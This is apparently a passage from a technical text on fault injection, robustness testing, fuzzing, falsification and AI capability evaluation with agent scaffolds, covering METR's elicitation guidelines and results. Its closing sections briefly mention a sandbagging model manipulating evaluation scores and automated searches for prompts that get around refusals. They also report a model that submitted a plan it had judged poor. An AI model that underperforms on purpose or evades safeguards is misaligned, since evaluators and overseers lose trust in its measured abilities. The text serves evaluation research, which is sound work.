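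In the final version, 4,019 faults produced errors, and the network failed to tolerate 18 of them. The percentages in the table imply that 13 of these disconnected one healthy node and 5 disconnected all three. Those 5 matter most to anyone relying on the network, because a single faulty controller brought down every node.

Using these results in a mathematical model of the network's reliability, the researchers predicted that the network would run 500 to 2,000 times as long as a single node before its first failure. For the lower figure, they assumed that losing several nodes at once always stops the network, and for the higher figure, that the network can survive losing two. Both figures depend on the faults injected at the pins fairly representing those that occur in service. They also depend on the main computers handling their own faults perfectly, which this campaign did not test.

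### Which faults belong in the denominator

The 99.55 per cent for Delta-4 leaves out the dormant faults. The more of those there are, the more it matters whether engineers count them. Suppose they inject 1,000 faults into the brake controller, of which 400 have any effect, and 20 of those 400 escape the defences. The fault tolerance coverage is then either

(400 − 20) / 400 = 95%, counting only the effective faults, or

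(1,000 − 20) / 1,000 = 98%, counting every injected fault.

Both percentages are correct, but an engineer who uses them to predict failures must multiply each by the matching fault rate. Suppose the controller has ten faults a year and, as in the test, four of them have an effect. Then 2 per cent of all ten faults and 5 per cent of the four effective ones both give 0.2 failures a year. An engineer who took the 2 per cent from a report that counted every fault, and applied it to only the four effective ones, would predict 0.08 failures a year, and the lift would fail two and a half times as often as that.

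Counting every fault also makes it easy to inflate the result. If the engineers inject another 1,000 faults into memory that the controller never reads, coverage rises from 98 to 99 per cent without any change to the controller. Coverage of effective faults stays at 95 per cent, so it is a better measure for comparing two sets of defences.

The problem was small for Delta-4, because about 93 per cent of the faults in a typical set of experiments produced errors. Counting all the faults would have raised the final coverage only from 99.55 to about 99.58 per cent. The problem is much larger for software injection. On MARS, up to 42 per cent of the bits flipped in stored data had no visible effect.

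AI evaluators face a similar choice when a model refuses a task or its tools crash. If they count those runs as failures, they may report a low success rate for a model that solves most tasks when it tries them and its tools work.

### Whether different injectors find the same failures

If several injectors caused the same errors, engineers could use the cheapest. The MARS researchers tested this by applying pin-forcing, radiation, electromagnetic interference and software injection to the same design running the same program. They could not see most errors directly, so they compared which of the computer's own checks detected something. Some were in the hardware and others in the operating system or the compiled program. Two *end-to-end* checks were there to catch errors that the others missed. One used a checksum (a number calculated from a message's contents to reveal corruption), and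 the other ran each task twice and compared the answers.

The physical injectors mostly set off the hardware checks. The end-to-end checks caught less than 4 per cent of the errors caused by radiation and no more than about 0.5 per cent of those caused by the other two physical methods. When the researchers flipped bits in the program's stored data, the end-to-end checks caught more than 95 per cent of the errors. Flipping bits in the program's instructions gave results closer to those of physical injection, with the hardware checks catching over 60 per cent of the errors. This is probably because a corrupted instruction can send the processor to an impossible address, which the hardware detects, while the processor handles a wrong number in the same way as a right one.

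The physical methods also differed from one another. Pin-forcing was the most effective at exercising the checks outside the processor chip. Interference produced almost only spurious interrupts when the probe was over the processor. These are requests for attention that the processor can't trace to any device. The researchers concluded that the four methods were largely complementary.

The choice of injection method affected whether a campaign found any failures. With both end-to-end checks on, pin-forcing, interference and software injection produced no violations of fail silence, but radiation aimed at the processor running the application produced them in about 0.5 per cent of cases. Engineers who had used only the first three methods would have reported perfect coverage.

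The researchers had not expected this, because running a task twice should expose an error that affects only one of the runs. They suspected that small latch-ups had escaped their protective device and lasted long enough to corrupt both runs in the same way. They added a third run with fixed inputs and a known answer. The violations disappeared, and the third run caught 0.8 per cent of the errors. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, since adding the run also changed the software's behaviour.

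With the duplicate runs switched off, flipping bits in the program's instructions caused more violations than any physical method, including radiation. Pin-forcing caused only three violations in 3,266 error reports across all configurations. Engineers who had used only pin-forcing could therefore have concluded that the duplicate runs were hardly necessary.

These results come from one computer design running one small program. They also compare the injectors with one another rather than with faults recorded in service, so they do not show which method is the most realistic. But they give a strong reason to doubt a claim of perfect coverage based on only one kind of injector.

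### Testing a reactor protection system

The NRC commissioned its study partly because risk assessments of nuclear plants did not yet include digital control systems, and it wanted to know whether fault injection could supply the numbers needed to include them. The system described here had four channels, each with its own processor, and the researchers injected faults into one of them during the simulated loss of coolant. In the memory tests, the system ordered a shutdown correctly every time. The researchers present their results as examples of what the method can measure and warn against using them to judge the equipment, which lacked some features of a full protection system.

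The researchers injected 5,743 faults into the processor's registers, which hold the values it is working on. According to the text, the system detected every fault that produced a response. However, the table lists all 5,743 as detected, even though 1,730 produced no response. The detection rate is 100 per cent either way, but only the 4,013 faults that produced a response are evidence for it.

For memory faults, the study chose the denominator differently. The researchers injected 5,274 faults. The system handled 3,299 of them, and the other 1,975 produced no response. To avoid claiming perfect coverage, the researchers counted one handled fault as a miss. The published coverage of 0.999697 equals 1 − 1/3,299, so they must have counted only the faults that produced a response.

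The same calculation suggests a probable misprint in the study's coverage figure for a second type of memory. There, 848 of 1,470 faults produced a response, which should give a coverage of 0.9988. The study prints 0.9998, but its published variance fits 0.9988. Anyone who used the printed figure in a risk assessment would underestimate the share of missed faults by a factor of about six.

Engineers also need to keep watching after they inject a fault, because the system can take several seconds to detect it. The system reported about 88 per cent of the detected memory faults within 1.6 seconds, but a smaller group took around 10 seconds, close to the 12-second limit. If the researchers had stopped watching after five seconds, they would have recorded that group as having no response. They suspected that the delay came from background self-tests that ran whenever the processor had time to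 spare.

The researchers forgot to record whether the faulty channel disconnected its outputs during those slow detections, and by the time they noticed, the equipment had been taken apart for another organisation to use. If the channel stayed connected, it could have kept sending wrong signals for several seconds. In a separate test of 250 register faults, the channel disconnected its outputs in all 156 cases where it detected an error, after an average of 17 milliseconds, but this does not show what happened in the slow cases.

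To waste fewer injections, the researchers also recorded which memory locations a program used and when, so that they could corrupt a value shortly before the program read it. In simulations, this raised the share of flipped bits that caused a wrong output from about 23 to 51 per cent. Such targeting also changes any coverage figure that counts every injected fault, so that figure is not comparable with one from a random campaign.

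### Injecting faults into a live service

A laboratory workload may leave out the conditions that make the real system fail. The video-streaming company Netflix responded to this problem by injecting faults into its service while customers were using it. Around 2010 it introduced Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen servers to check that the rest of the service keeps working without them. The practice became known as *chaos engineering*.

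The engineers first choose a measure of normal service, such as the number of customers who start a video each second. They predict that it will stay steady despite a fault, perhaps a lost server or a slow database reply. They then inject the fault for one group of customers and compare that group with an unaffected one, which serves the same purpose as the golden node.

Netflix limits the damage from the faults it injects. It ran Chaos Monkey during working hours, when engineers were available to make repairs. Its later tools expose only a small share of customers to a fault and stop the experiment automatically if the service deteriorates too far. Engineers can begin with very few customers and include more as their confidence grows.

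These precautions also limit what engineers can learn from the experiment. If a fault makes one customer in a hundred repeat a request, the remaining servers may cope, but they could be overwhelmed if every customer did so at once. The method is suitable only when any harm it causes would be brief and reversible. Netflix can risk interrupting a few films, but a lift company could not responsibly test its brake controller this way with passengers on board.

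## Testing with invalid inputs and extreme conditions

Testers can also attack a system through its ordinary inputs and its surroundings, without changing its internals. They might send the lift controller a request for floor minus one, or run it in an oven. There are far more such conditions than anyone can try, so it matters a lot how testers choose among them. Some work through a list of values that have caused trouble before, while others choose at random or use the result of one test to choose the next.

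### A table of awkward values

In the 1990s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Ballista, a tool that calls software functions with mixtures of valid and invalid values. *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components* (Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek, 1998) gives the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket as an example of a robustness failure. The rocket's designers had reused Ariane 4 navigation software, which could not handle the new rocket's flight conditions.

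The researchers tested POSIX, a standard set of functions that programs call to have the operating system open files, reserve memory and do other tasks. Writing separate tests for all 233 functions would have taken a long time, so they wrote test values for each type of data instead. For a whole number, the values included 0, 1, −1 and the largest number the machine could hold. For a file, they included one open for reading, an empty one, and one the tester had deleted after opening it. The functions used only 20 types of data, and 190 values covered them all.

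Ballista then combines the values automatically. The function that reads from a file takes a file, an area of memory and a length. The table has 13, 15 and 16 values for these, which makes 13 × 15 × 16 = 3,120 tests. For the seven functions with more than 5,000 combinations, Ballista tried a random 5,000. The researchers found that this sampling changed the measured failure rate by less than one percentage point.

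The table needs valid values as well as invalid ones, because one invalid value can hide the effect of another. On several systems, the function that writes to a file returned normally whenever the length was zero, even if the memory address was invalid. It crashed only when the tester combined the bad address with a sensible length.

Ballista's builders graded the outcomes on the CRASH scale, which Koopman, Sung and colleagues, in *Comparing Operating Systems Using Robustness Benchmarks*, had defined earlier.

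| Grade | What happens | Could Ballista detect it in 1998? |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | The whole system crashes or hangs | Yes |
| Restart | The program making the call hangs | Yes |
| Abort | The program making the call ends abnormally | Yes |
| Silent | The function reports no error when it should | No |
| Hindering | The function reports the wrong error | No |

Kropp and colleagues tested ten operating systems, and on each, between 42 and 63 per cent of the functions failed at least one test. The average failure rate per function ranged from 10 per cent on AIX to 23 per cent on QNX. HP-UX, Irix and LynxOS each had one function that crashed the whole machine. Kropp and colleagues left those crashes out of the failure rates because the records were hard to preserve when the machine went down. They also warned that the rates do not predict how often the software would fail in normal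 use, when most inputs are valid.

### Why silent failures are hard to count

A tester can detect a crash by checking the operating system's report of how the program ended, and a hang by setting a timer, without knowing what the function was supposed to do. A function that fails silently returns on time and reports success. To recognise the failure, the tester would need to know the correct response to each of the 3,120 combinations, and to every combination for the other functions. Ballista's builders designed it to avoid that work, so a function they listed as free of failures might still have failed silently many times.

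Koopman and DeVale (2000), in *The exception handling effectiveness of POSIX operating systems*, extended the tests to 15 systems and examined how functions handled exceptional inputs. Depending on the system, the functions returned an error code in 55 to 76 per cent of these tests, ended abnormally in 18 to 33 per cent, and gave no sign of a problem in about 6 to 19 per cent. Some of these last cases may be harmless. For example, a function asked to write zero bytes does not need to check the memory address.

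Testers can find some silent failures by comparing systems. If fourteen operating systems return an error for the same call and a fifteenth reports success, the fifteenth has probably failed silently. This method misses any mistake that all the systems make, and there may be no second system to compare with.

### From line noise to guided fuzzing

Ballista's test values came from its programmers' experience of what tends to go wrong, whereas *fuzzing* began with random characters. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1990) explain in *An empirical study of the reliability of UNIX utilities* that one of them was working from home over a telephone line during a storm when the rain added stray characters to the commands. Some of these characters crashed the programs. The researchers then generated random characters, fed them to UNIX's standard utilities, and watched only for crashes and hangs.

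Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) tested almost 90 utilities on each of six versions of UNIX, one of which had been through commercial product testing. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of Operating System Utilities*, their first report of the work, found that between 24 and 33 per cent of the utilities failed, depending on the version. Colleagues in industry suggested that a "real" operating system such as Windows would do better, but when Miller's group tested Windows in 2000 and macOS in 2006, both did worse than UNIX.

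Random characters work well for testing programs that accept almost any input, but much less well for programs that check their input first. Suppose the lift controller ignores any maintenance message that does not begin with a particular four-byte code. Each byte has 256 possible values, so a random message has a 1 in 256⁴ chance, or about 1 in 4.3 billion, of passing the check. At a thousand messages a second, a fuzzer would take about 50 days on average to reach the code that runs after the check.

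Modern fuzzers such as AFL, which Michał Zalewski released in 2013, record which parts of a program's code each input reaches. If an input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer saves that input and changes it slightly to make new ones.

Suppose the controller checks the four bytes one after another and stops at the first wrong one. A message with the correct first byte gets one step further, so the fuzzer saves it and works on the second byte. If the fuzzer changes one of the four bytes at random each time, it has a 1 in 4 chance of picking the right position and a 1 in 256 chance of picking the right value, so it needs about 1,024 attempts for each byte and 4,096 for the whole code, which takes about four seconds.

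The gain depends on the intermediate steps. If the controller compares all four bytes in a single operation, a message with three correct bytes runs the same code as a message with none, and the guided fuzzer needs billions of attempts again. Some fuzzers avoid this by splitting such comparisons into single-byte comparisons before the test starts.

Reaching new code also doesn't necessarily bring a fuzzer closer to finding a failure. It may run every line of the brake routine without supplying the combination of load and speed that makes the routine fail. The fuzzer also needs a way to recognise failures, and by default it recognises only crashes and hangs.

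Fuzzing remains attractive because it takes little preparation. Johansson, Suri and Murphy compared it with bit flips and Ballista-style data-type errors at the interface between an operating system and its device drivers. Fuzzing took less effort to implement but was less precise, while bit flips took more time and gave more detailed results. They proposed combining fuzzing with bit flips.

### Robots that receive impossible numbers

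A robot or self-driving vehicle usually runs many programs that exchange messages about speeds, distances and positions. In *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software*, Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues (2018) adapted Ballista's approach for these messages. Over five years they tested 17 real robots, autonomy systems and software libraries, both commercial and academic. They found hundreds of bugs and analysed more than 150 of them.

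Koopman (2018), who worked on both projects, describes how the tool tests a ground vehicle. It intercepts messages on the vehicle's internal network and changes some of the values according to their data type, so the vehicle receives a mix of normal and exceptional messages. A separate monitor reads the traffic and checks *invariants*, which are conditions that must always hold, such as a maximum speed. This lets testers catch some of the silent failures that Ballista missed, if someone has written the right invariant.

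The bugs included mishandling of floating-point numbers, the format in which computers store most measurements. The format has a value called NaN, "not a number", which results from calculations such as zero divided by zero. Any test of whether NaN is larger or smaller than a number returns "false". Suppose a robot must stop if the distance to an obstacle is less than 2 metres. If the distance is NaN, the condition is false and the robot keeps moving. If the rule were instead that the robot moves only when the distance is more than 2 metres, the robot would stop.

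A bug in one program matters only if the other programs can send it the input that triggers the bug. If the distance sensor's software never produces NaN, the robot in the example is safe from this bug until someone replaces the sensor. The Carnegie Mellon researchers later built tools that start from a bug in one component and search for an input to the whole system that triggers it. If the search succeeds, the developers have a recording they can replay. If it fails, the bug may still be reachable in some way the tools did not try.

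### Heating and shaking until something breaks

Hardware engineers face the same question about relevance when they test a product beyond its specified limits. In *highly accelerated life testing* (HALT), they put a few early units in a chamber and increase the stress in steps. They may lower the temperature ten degrees at a time, then raise it, then switch rapidly between hot and cold while shaking the units. They check each unit at every step to find its *operating limit*, where it stops working but recovers once conditions ease, and its *destruct limit*, where the damage is permanent. After a failure, they look for the cause, strengthen or bypass the weak part, and continue until something else breaks.

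A break under these conditions does not by itself show that the product is defective, since almost anything breaks eventually. The engineers have to decide whether the same mechanism could cause a failure in service. If strong vibration cracks a solder joint on the lift controller, years of weaker vibration from the motor might crack it too, so they redesign the joint. If a plastic cover softens at 130 °C but the machine room never gets above 40 °C, they can keep the cover as it is.

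Manufacturers decide whether a failure counts after seeing the result, so they could explain away every inconvenient one, which is the kind of escape Popper wanted to exclude. A sensible precaution is to dismiss a failure only when there is a physical reason it could not happen in service. Stress above the specification is not a sufficient reason, because highly accelerated life testing (HALT) exceeds the specification on purpose.

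HALT produces a list of weak points and does not estimate how long the product will last. For that, engineers use milder, quantitative *accelerated life tests*. A common model of ageing, the Arrhenius equation, gives the factor by which heat speeds up a chemical process:

factor = exp[(E/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

Here T₁ is the normal temperature and T₂ the test temperature, both in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is the activation energy, which determines how sensitive the process is to heat. With an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, a component that normally runs at 40 °C ages about 65 times faster at 100 °C, so 1,000 hours in the chamber are equivalent to more than seven years of normal use. The calculation holds only if the same process causes the failures at both temperatures. If engineers raise the temperature until something melts, they can't convert the result into years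 of normal use.

### Turning a requirement into a number

Ballista and the early fuzzers treat every passed test alike. In *falsification*, a tool measures how close each test came to a violation and uses that measurement to choose the next test. Researchers use it mainly on simulations of computer-controlled machines, such as cars and aircraft.

Suppose two lift cars share a shaft, as they do in some tall buildings, and must always stay at least 5 metres apart. The tool runs a simulation and calculates

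margin = smallest distance between the cars − 5 metres.

The margin is positive if the cars kept far enough apart and negative if they did not. (Researchers call this number "robustness", which is unfortunate, because robustness testing does not use it.)

Suppose the upper car is stationary and the lower one approaches at 3 metres per second. The controller should brake when the gap is 12 metres, but the sensor reading arrives late. The lower car travels 3 metres for every second of delay, then needs another v²/(2a) metres to stop, where v is its speed and a its deceleration. The testers may delay the reading by up to 0.7 seconds. They may also vary the deceleration between 0.9 and 1.0 metres per second squared, because a full car brakes less sharply.

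| Run | Delay (s) | Deceleration (m/s²) | Smallest distance (m) | Margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 6.9 | +1.9 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 5.7 | +0.7 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 5.2 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 4.9 | −0.1 |

A tester who saw only pass or fail would see three identical passes and have no reason to prefer one to another. The margins show that a longer delay and weaker braking both bring the cars closer together, so the tool lengthens the delay and weakens the braking further, and finds the violation in the fourth run. Choosing both values at random within their limits would produce a violation about once in 230 runs. Algebra would also solve this example, but a real simulator may have dozens of inputs and no formula to solve.

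Engineers write more complicated requirements in *signal temporal logic*, which has fixed rules for calculating the margin. If two conditions must both hold, the tool uses the smaller of their margins. If a condition must hold throughout a period, the tool uses the lowest margin in that period. If the condition only has to hold once during the period, it uses the highest.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) illustrates the method with a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. The tool sets the throttle at seven moments and the brake at three. The car reached 119.6 within the 20 seconds when the tool applied full throttle at the first three moments and none afterwards. It reached 120.2, violating the requirement, when the tool applied full throttle throughout.

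### The most likely way to collide

A tool that only lowers the margin may find a violation that would almost never happen. For example, two aircraft can collide if both pilots ignore every warning while their sensors fail, but knowing this does not help improve the warnings. *Adaptive stress testing* therefore searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applies the method to ACAS X, which tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to replace an older system, TCAS, and it has since been accepted as the next international standard. The researchers belonged to the team validating ACAS X and received prototypes to test in simulation. They looked for near mid-air collisions, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two aircraft passing within 100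 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

The simulator contained models of the sensors, the aircraft and the pilots, all of which behaved partly at random. The search controlled them indirectly by choosing a seed at every step, the starting number from which the simulator generated its random values. The same seeds always produced the same encounter, so the researchers could replay any collision they found.

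The search scored each run by adding up the logarithms of its events' probabilities, which ranks runs in the same order as multiplying the probabilities. For example, a collision that needs one event with a probability of 1 in 100 scores −4.6, which is better than the −9.0 for a collision that needs three independent events, each with a probability of 1 in 20. A run that ended without a near collision received the worst possible score, however close the aircraft had come. The method also lets researchers give credit to runs that come close, which helps when collisions are too rare for the search to find many by chance.

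The team tested encounters involving two or three aircraft. They also searched for differences between ACAS X and TCAS, since a replacement should not introduce collisions that the old system would have prevented. They reported their findings to the developers, who could use them to improve ACAS X and assess the remaining risk.

All of this depends on the simulator behaving like real aircraft and pilots. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), developers also fly scripted encounters in controlled airspace, partly to check the simulation. ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, went through two major series of these flights and then a nine-month evaluation across the United States.

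### What the falsification competition missed

Developers of falsification tools have compared them every year since 2017 on a shared set of simulated machines. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, which included eight tools. Each tool had ten attempts at each requirement it supported, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. The organisers reran many of the submitted inputs to confirm that they violated the requirements. Their checker rejected some because the throttle was at exactly 61.2 degrees, which the rules did not allow, but the tool had used slightly smaller values that the file format had rounded up.

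No tool was best at everything, and the organisers did not name a winner. The results for the speed limit of 120 were especially uneven. In the version of the problem with a fixed input format, random testing found no violation in ten attempts totalling 15,000 simulations. Two of the specialised tools also failed in every attempt. GLLMPro, which uses the language model GPT-5 to suggest inputs, found a violation in the first simulation of all ten attempts.

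Any driver could have suggested testing full throttle with no brake. Random testing does so badly because even full throttle takes the car only just over the limit, so almost any lower setting keeps it within the limit. An engineer who knew only that 15,000 random tests had found no violation might have been quite confident that the car met the requirement, even though holding the pedal down violates it.

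GLLMPro did worse than random testing on a requirement about fourth gear, needing an average of 161 simulations compared with 48 for random testing. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues also had trouble with gears when they built a similar tool. A gear is a whole number, so the margin stays the same over a wide range of inputs and then jumps. While the margin is flat, it doesn't show whether a change has helped. Requirements that combine different units can cause a related problem. If one condition uses engine speed, measured in thousands of revolutions, and another uses the car's speed, measured in tens, the larger numbers can hide changes in the smaller ones.

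The number of simulations can also understate the effort behind a result. According to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), the most successful tool in 2019 needed only one simulation on some problems, but it had to be trained first.

One of the machines is a steam condenser, whose pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 in the last five seconds of the simulation. No entrant found a violation in 2026, but in 2025 a tool called FReaK had found one in all ten attempts, after an average of 45 simulations. FReaK builds a simplified mathematical model of the machine and calculates which inputs should come closest to a violation. It did not take part in 2026, and without the 2025 results the requirement would have seemed to survive a thorough search.

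Part-X, a method in one of the competing toolkits, also estimates what share of possible inputs would violate a requirement. For the steam condenser, in the version where each team chose its own input format, its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.00 to 0.00, yet FReaK found violations in that version. Both results can be correct, because the violating inputs may be extremely rare and the teams' formats may have left out different inputs.

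### Whether AI evaluators can measure closeness

Guided fuzzers and falsification tools beat random testing when they can rank two tests that both passed. An AI evaluator similarly needs to rank two prompts when a model fails a task with both and only one is worth developing further.

Long tasks let an evaluator roughly rank elicitation methods. In AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company, an evaluator can distinguish a scaffold that gets the model to step 10 from one that gets it to step 16. But the steps are not equally hard, and if the model gets stuck at the same step whatever the evaluator tries, the count stays flat, just as the margin does for the car's gears. Short tasks often give only a pass or a fail. Repeating them helps distinguish a prompt that works three times in ten from one that works once in ten, but it doesn't help the evaluator choose between two prompts that never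 work. If a task has a single correct answer, an evaluator may be able to measure the probability the model assigns to it. This is harder to do for an attack on a network, which can succeed in many ways.

Refusals are easier to grade. Researchers have built programs that search for prompts to get around them, guided by the probability that the model will begin its reply with a phrase of agreement. This measure can also mislead, since a model may begin by agreeing and then provide nothing useful.

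The measurements also differ in how much the system under test can influence them. The lift controller can change the distance between the cars only by moving them, but a language model writes the answers that the evaluator scores. A sandbagging model could therefore keep the score flat, or make a good prompt look worse than a bad one.

A search can sometimes do without a graded measure if whoever runs it understands the system. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested this with a small language model on the speed-limit problem. When they gave it only numbered inputs and the margins of its earlier attempts, it needed about 25 simulations on average and failed one time in ten. When they also told it the requirement and which inputs were the throttle and the brake, it succeeded every time, in 1.4 simulations on average. AI evaluators often have to rely on this kind of knowledge. Someone who has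 broken into real networks can tell which of two failed attempts was closer to working.

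## Giving a model tools and an agent scaffold

When a model fails a test, an evaluator can often improve its next attempt by changing only the scaffold, the software around the model (many researchers call it a *harness*). Switching scaffolds made almost no difference in some studies, but in one it raised a model's score by 28 percentage points. Evaluators may therefore wrongly conclude that a model lacks an ability when it only had the wrong scaffold.

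### The loop of reasoning, action and feedback

A language model only produces text, so a program called a scaffold has to turn some of that text into actions. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, used a simple scaffold to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2024. The scaffold sends the model the task and a transcript of the work so far. The model replies with a command, usually after some reasoning. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the transcript and sends the longer transcript back. This continues until the model submits an answer or runs out of tokens or time.

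Suppose the task is to find out why a web server will not start. The model calls a tool to read the server's log, and the scaffold returns the contents. The log shows that a file is missing, so the model searches for it, finds it in the wrong folder and moves it. Without a scaffold, the model could only have listed the usual reasons servers fail to start.

On a long task, the transcript outgrows the *context window*, the amount of text the model can read at once. METR's scaffold then removed the middle of the transcript and kept the instructions, the first few actions and the most recent ones. If the removed part contained the missing file's name, the model might fail unless it found the name again. Other scaffolds replace the older part with a summary, which can also omit something important.

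This basic loop is called ReAct, because the model alternates between reasoning and acting. More elaborate scaffolds add steps or divide the work among several copies of the model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compares ReAct with two of these. In the first, the model writes a complete plan without using any tools, then carries it out under a fresh prompt. In the second, called Planner-Actor-Rater, one copy suggests the next steps, another carries them out, and a third decides whether the answer needs more work.

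Some scaffolds compare possible actions before taking one. In METR's Triframe, one copy of the model gives strategic advice, several others each propose an action, and further copies rate the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated action. An earlier METR scaffold generated eight possible actions at each step and chose between them with a *reward model*, a version of the same model that METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions. This roughly doubled the number of tokens needed for each step.

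Commercial products are often simpler than one might expect. METR describes OpenAI's Codex as a plain loop with a good file-editing tool, and Anthropic's Claude Code as a loop that can start extra copies of the model to search code or plan. Both have long prompts that include an instruction to keep a to-do list. That advice can backfire. In one run with Claude Code, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway instead of starting again.

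### METR's procedure for improving a scaffold

The clearest public procedure for this is METR's 2024 set of guidelines for estimating what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work.

Evaluators first make sure the model can follow instructions and use tools, which may take fine-tuning. At a minimum, the scaffold must let the model reason before it acts, use a command line, and handle tasks longer than its context window. If evaluators have several versions of the model or the scaffold, they should use whichever performs best.

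Evaluators then divide their tasks into a *development set*, on which they may improve the scaffold as often as they like, and a *test set*, which they keep for the final measurement. A scaffold adjusted many times for the same tasks may contain advice that helps only with those tasks, so its score on them would be misleading.

The guidelines sort failures into three kinds and treat each differently.

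| Kind of failure | Example | On the development set | On the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The scaffold cuts off part of the instructions, or the model refuses the task | Repair every one | Repair it and run the task again, patch it and continue the run, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Make an honest attempt to fix it | Leave it as a failure |
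| Tradeoff | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix at least the most important kinds | Leave it as a failure, unless the evaluators decided earlier to patch this kind |

A failure is spurious if an easy repair would work on nearly all tasks. An attentive person without special expertise should be able to spot and correct the mistake, and the model should err in the same direction each time. For example, if a model always gives up too early, evaluators can probably correct that. If it sometimes gives up too early and sometimes persists too long, it may be bad at judging its own progress, which is harder to fix.

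Counting spurious failures as successes can change the result substantially. Suppose a model succeeds in 40 of 100 test runs, fails 30 for spurious reasons and fails 30 for real ones. Its score is 40 per cent if the evaluators count every failure, 57 per cent if they discard the spurious ones, and 70 per cent if they count those as successes. The last figure is probably too high, since a model that stopped refusing a task might still get it wrong. But overestimating an ability is the safer error for someone who wants to claim that the model lacks it.

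Evaluators may stop improving the scaffold once they have repaired or patched every spurious failure on the development set and dealt with all other major kinds of failure. If new kinds keep appearing as they fix old ones, they may also stop after dealing with the five most important causes. This limits the work, but it also lets evaluators stop while repairs are still raising the score.

After the final runs, the evaluators compare the model's scores on the development and test sets. If the model did much better on the development set, particularly if it failed the test tasks in different ways, they may have fitted the scaffold too closely to the development tasks. Ideally they would then test a less specialised version to see whether the adjustments had lowered the test score. METR also warns that a model that fails even easy tasks may have a faulty scaffold, and that a score that falls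 when evaluators exclude or repeat runs suggests that someone is manipulating the result.

Finally, the evaluators read every test run that fell short of the best possible score, write down why it did, and sign a declaration. It states that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is large enough. Under a footnote to the first statement, they do not have to rule out that another team could try 100 strategies and find one that brings a large gain within a week. They only have to declare that no known method would predictably do so. An honest team that knows few methods could therefore sign, which is one reason METR suggests asking another team to try to beat the result.

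When METR published this procedure, it had not carried out a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure are distinct. It described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

### How METR's later evaluations used the guidelines

METR applied this way of sorting failures to GPT-4o. Trained annotators identified the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. METR classified 78 of these (51 per cent) as spurious, 68 (45 per cent) as real and 6 (4 per cent) as tradeoffs. About half of the failures therefore seemed repairable without improving the model's underlying ability.

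To check this, METR took ten failed runs in which the model had suddenly jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning did not support, and repaired that mistake by hand. The researchers rewound each run to that point, generated several possible next actions and continued with the first one that avoided the mistake, repeating this whenever it happened again. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. Three of the six that still failed got stuck repeating the same action until the tokens ran out, so repairing one fault had exposed another. METR reports no comparison with runs restarted from the same point without the repair, and some of the four might have succeeded that way too.

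A few months later, METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. The two models did no better than the best public model METR had already evaluated, but METR could not confidently set an upper limit on their capabilities.

METR now reports most results as a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's evaluators still choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small development set. They then run every task in a larger test set six times, look for cheating and check whether the model had enough tokens.

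Treatment of spurious failures on the test set seems to have become stricter. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, it estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. It had read many of the failed runs of an earlier version of the model and found seven tasks that were broken or ambiguous. It recalculated the horizon without those tasks, rather than counting the failed runs on them as successes, and got 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this procedure highly biased because it had examined only failures. A task that a bug made too easy would have stayed in.

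METR also relies on statements from the developer. OpenAI assured METR that the model's relevant capabilities had not been artificially suppressed, and that METR had received any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a similar "assurance checklist" as new in the evaluation of GPT-5. A developer knows much better than outsiders how to get good results from its model, so these statements fill a gap in the evaluators' declaration. But METR did not verify them, and a developer may prefer a low score.

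### Three measurements of what scaffolding adds

In 2024 METR measured how much OpenAI's post-training, and then METR's own additions, improved GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks. With METR's simplest scaffold, the model succeeded on 5 per cent of the tasks before post-training and 30 per cent after OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions and use tools. METR then added better prompts, more tools and a reward model that chose between eight actions. Success rose to 38 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant.

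METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to raise a model's abilities dramatically once its developer has trained it competently for this kind of work. METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the 5 per cent was probably too low. It had also left out many obvious techniques and could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's service, so others might have got well past 38 per cent.

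In a February 2026 note, METR tested whether commercial scaffolds would beat its own. It ran Opus 4.5 with both Claude Code and METR's ReAct scaffold, and GPT-5 with both Codex and METR's Triframe. To see how much the results depended on its choice of tasks, METR redrew the tasks at random many times and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of these redraws, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant, and giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

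METR suggested that these products do better when a person regularly checks the work. GPT-5 often ended its Codex runs by offering further help to a user who did not exist. METR also thought its connections to both products were still rough, and that a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might have done better with it.

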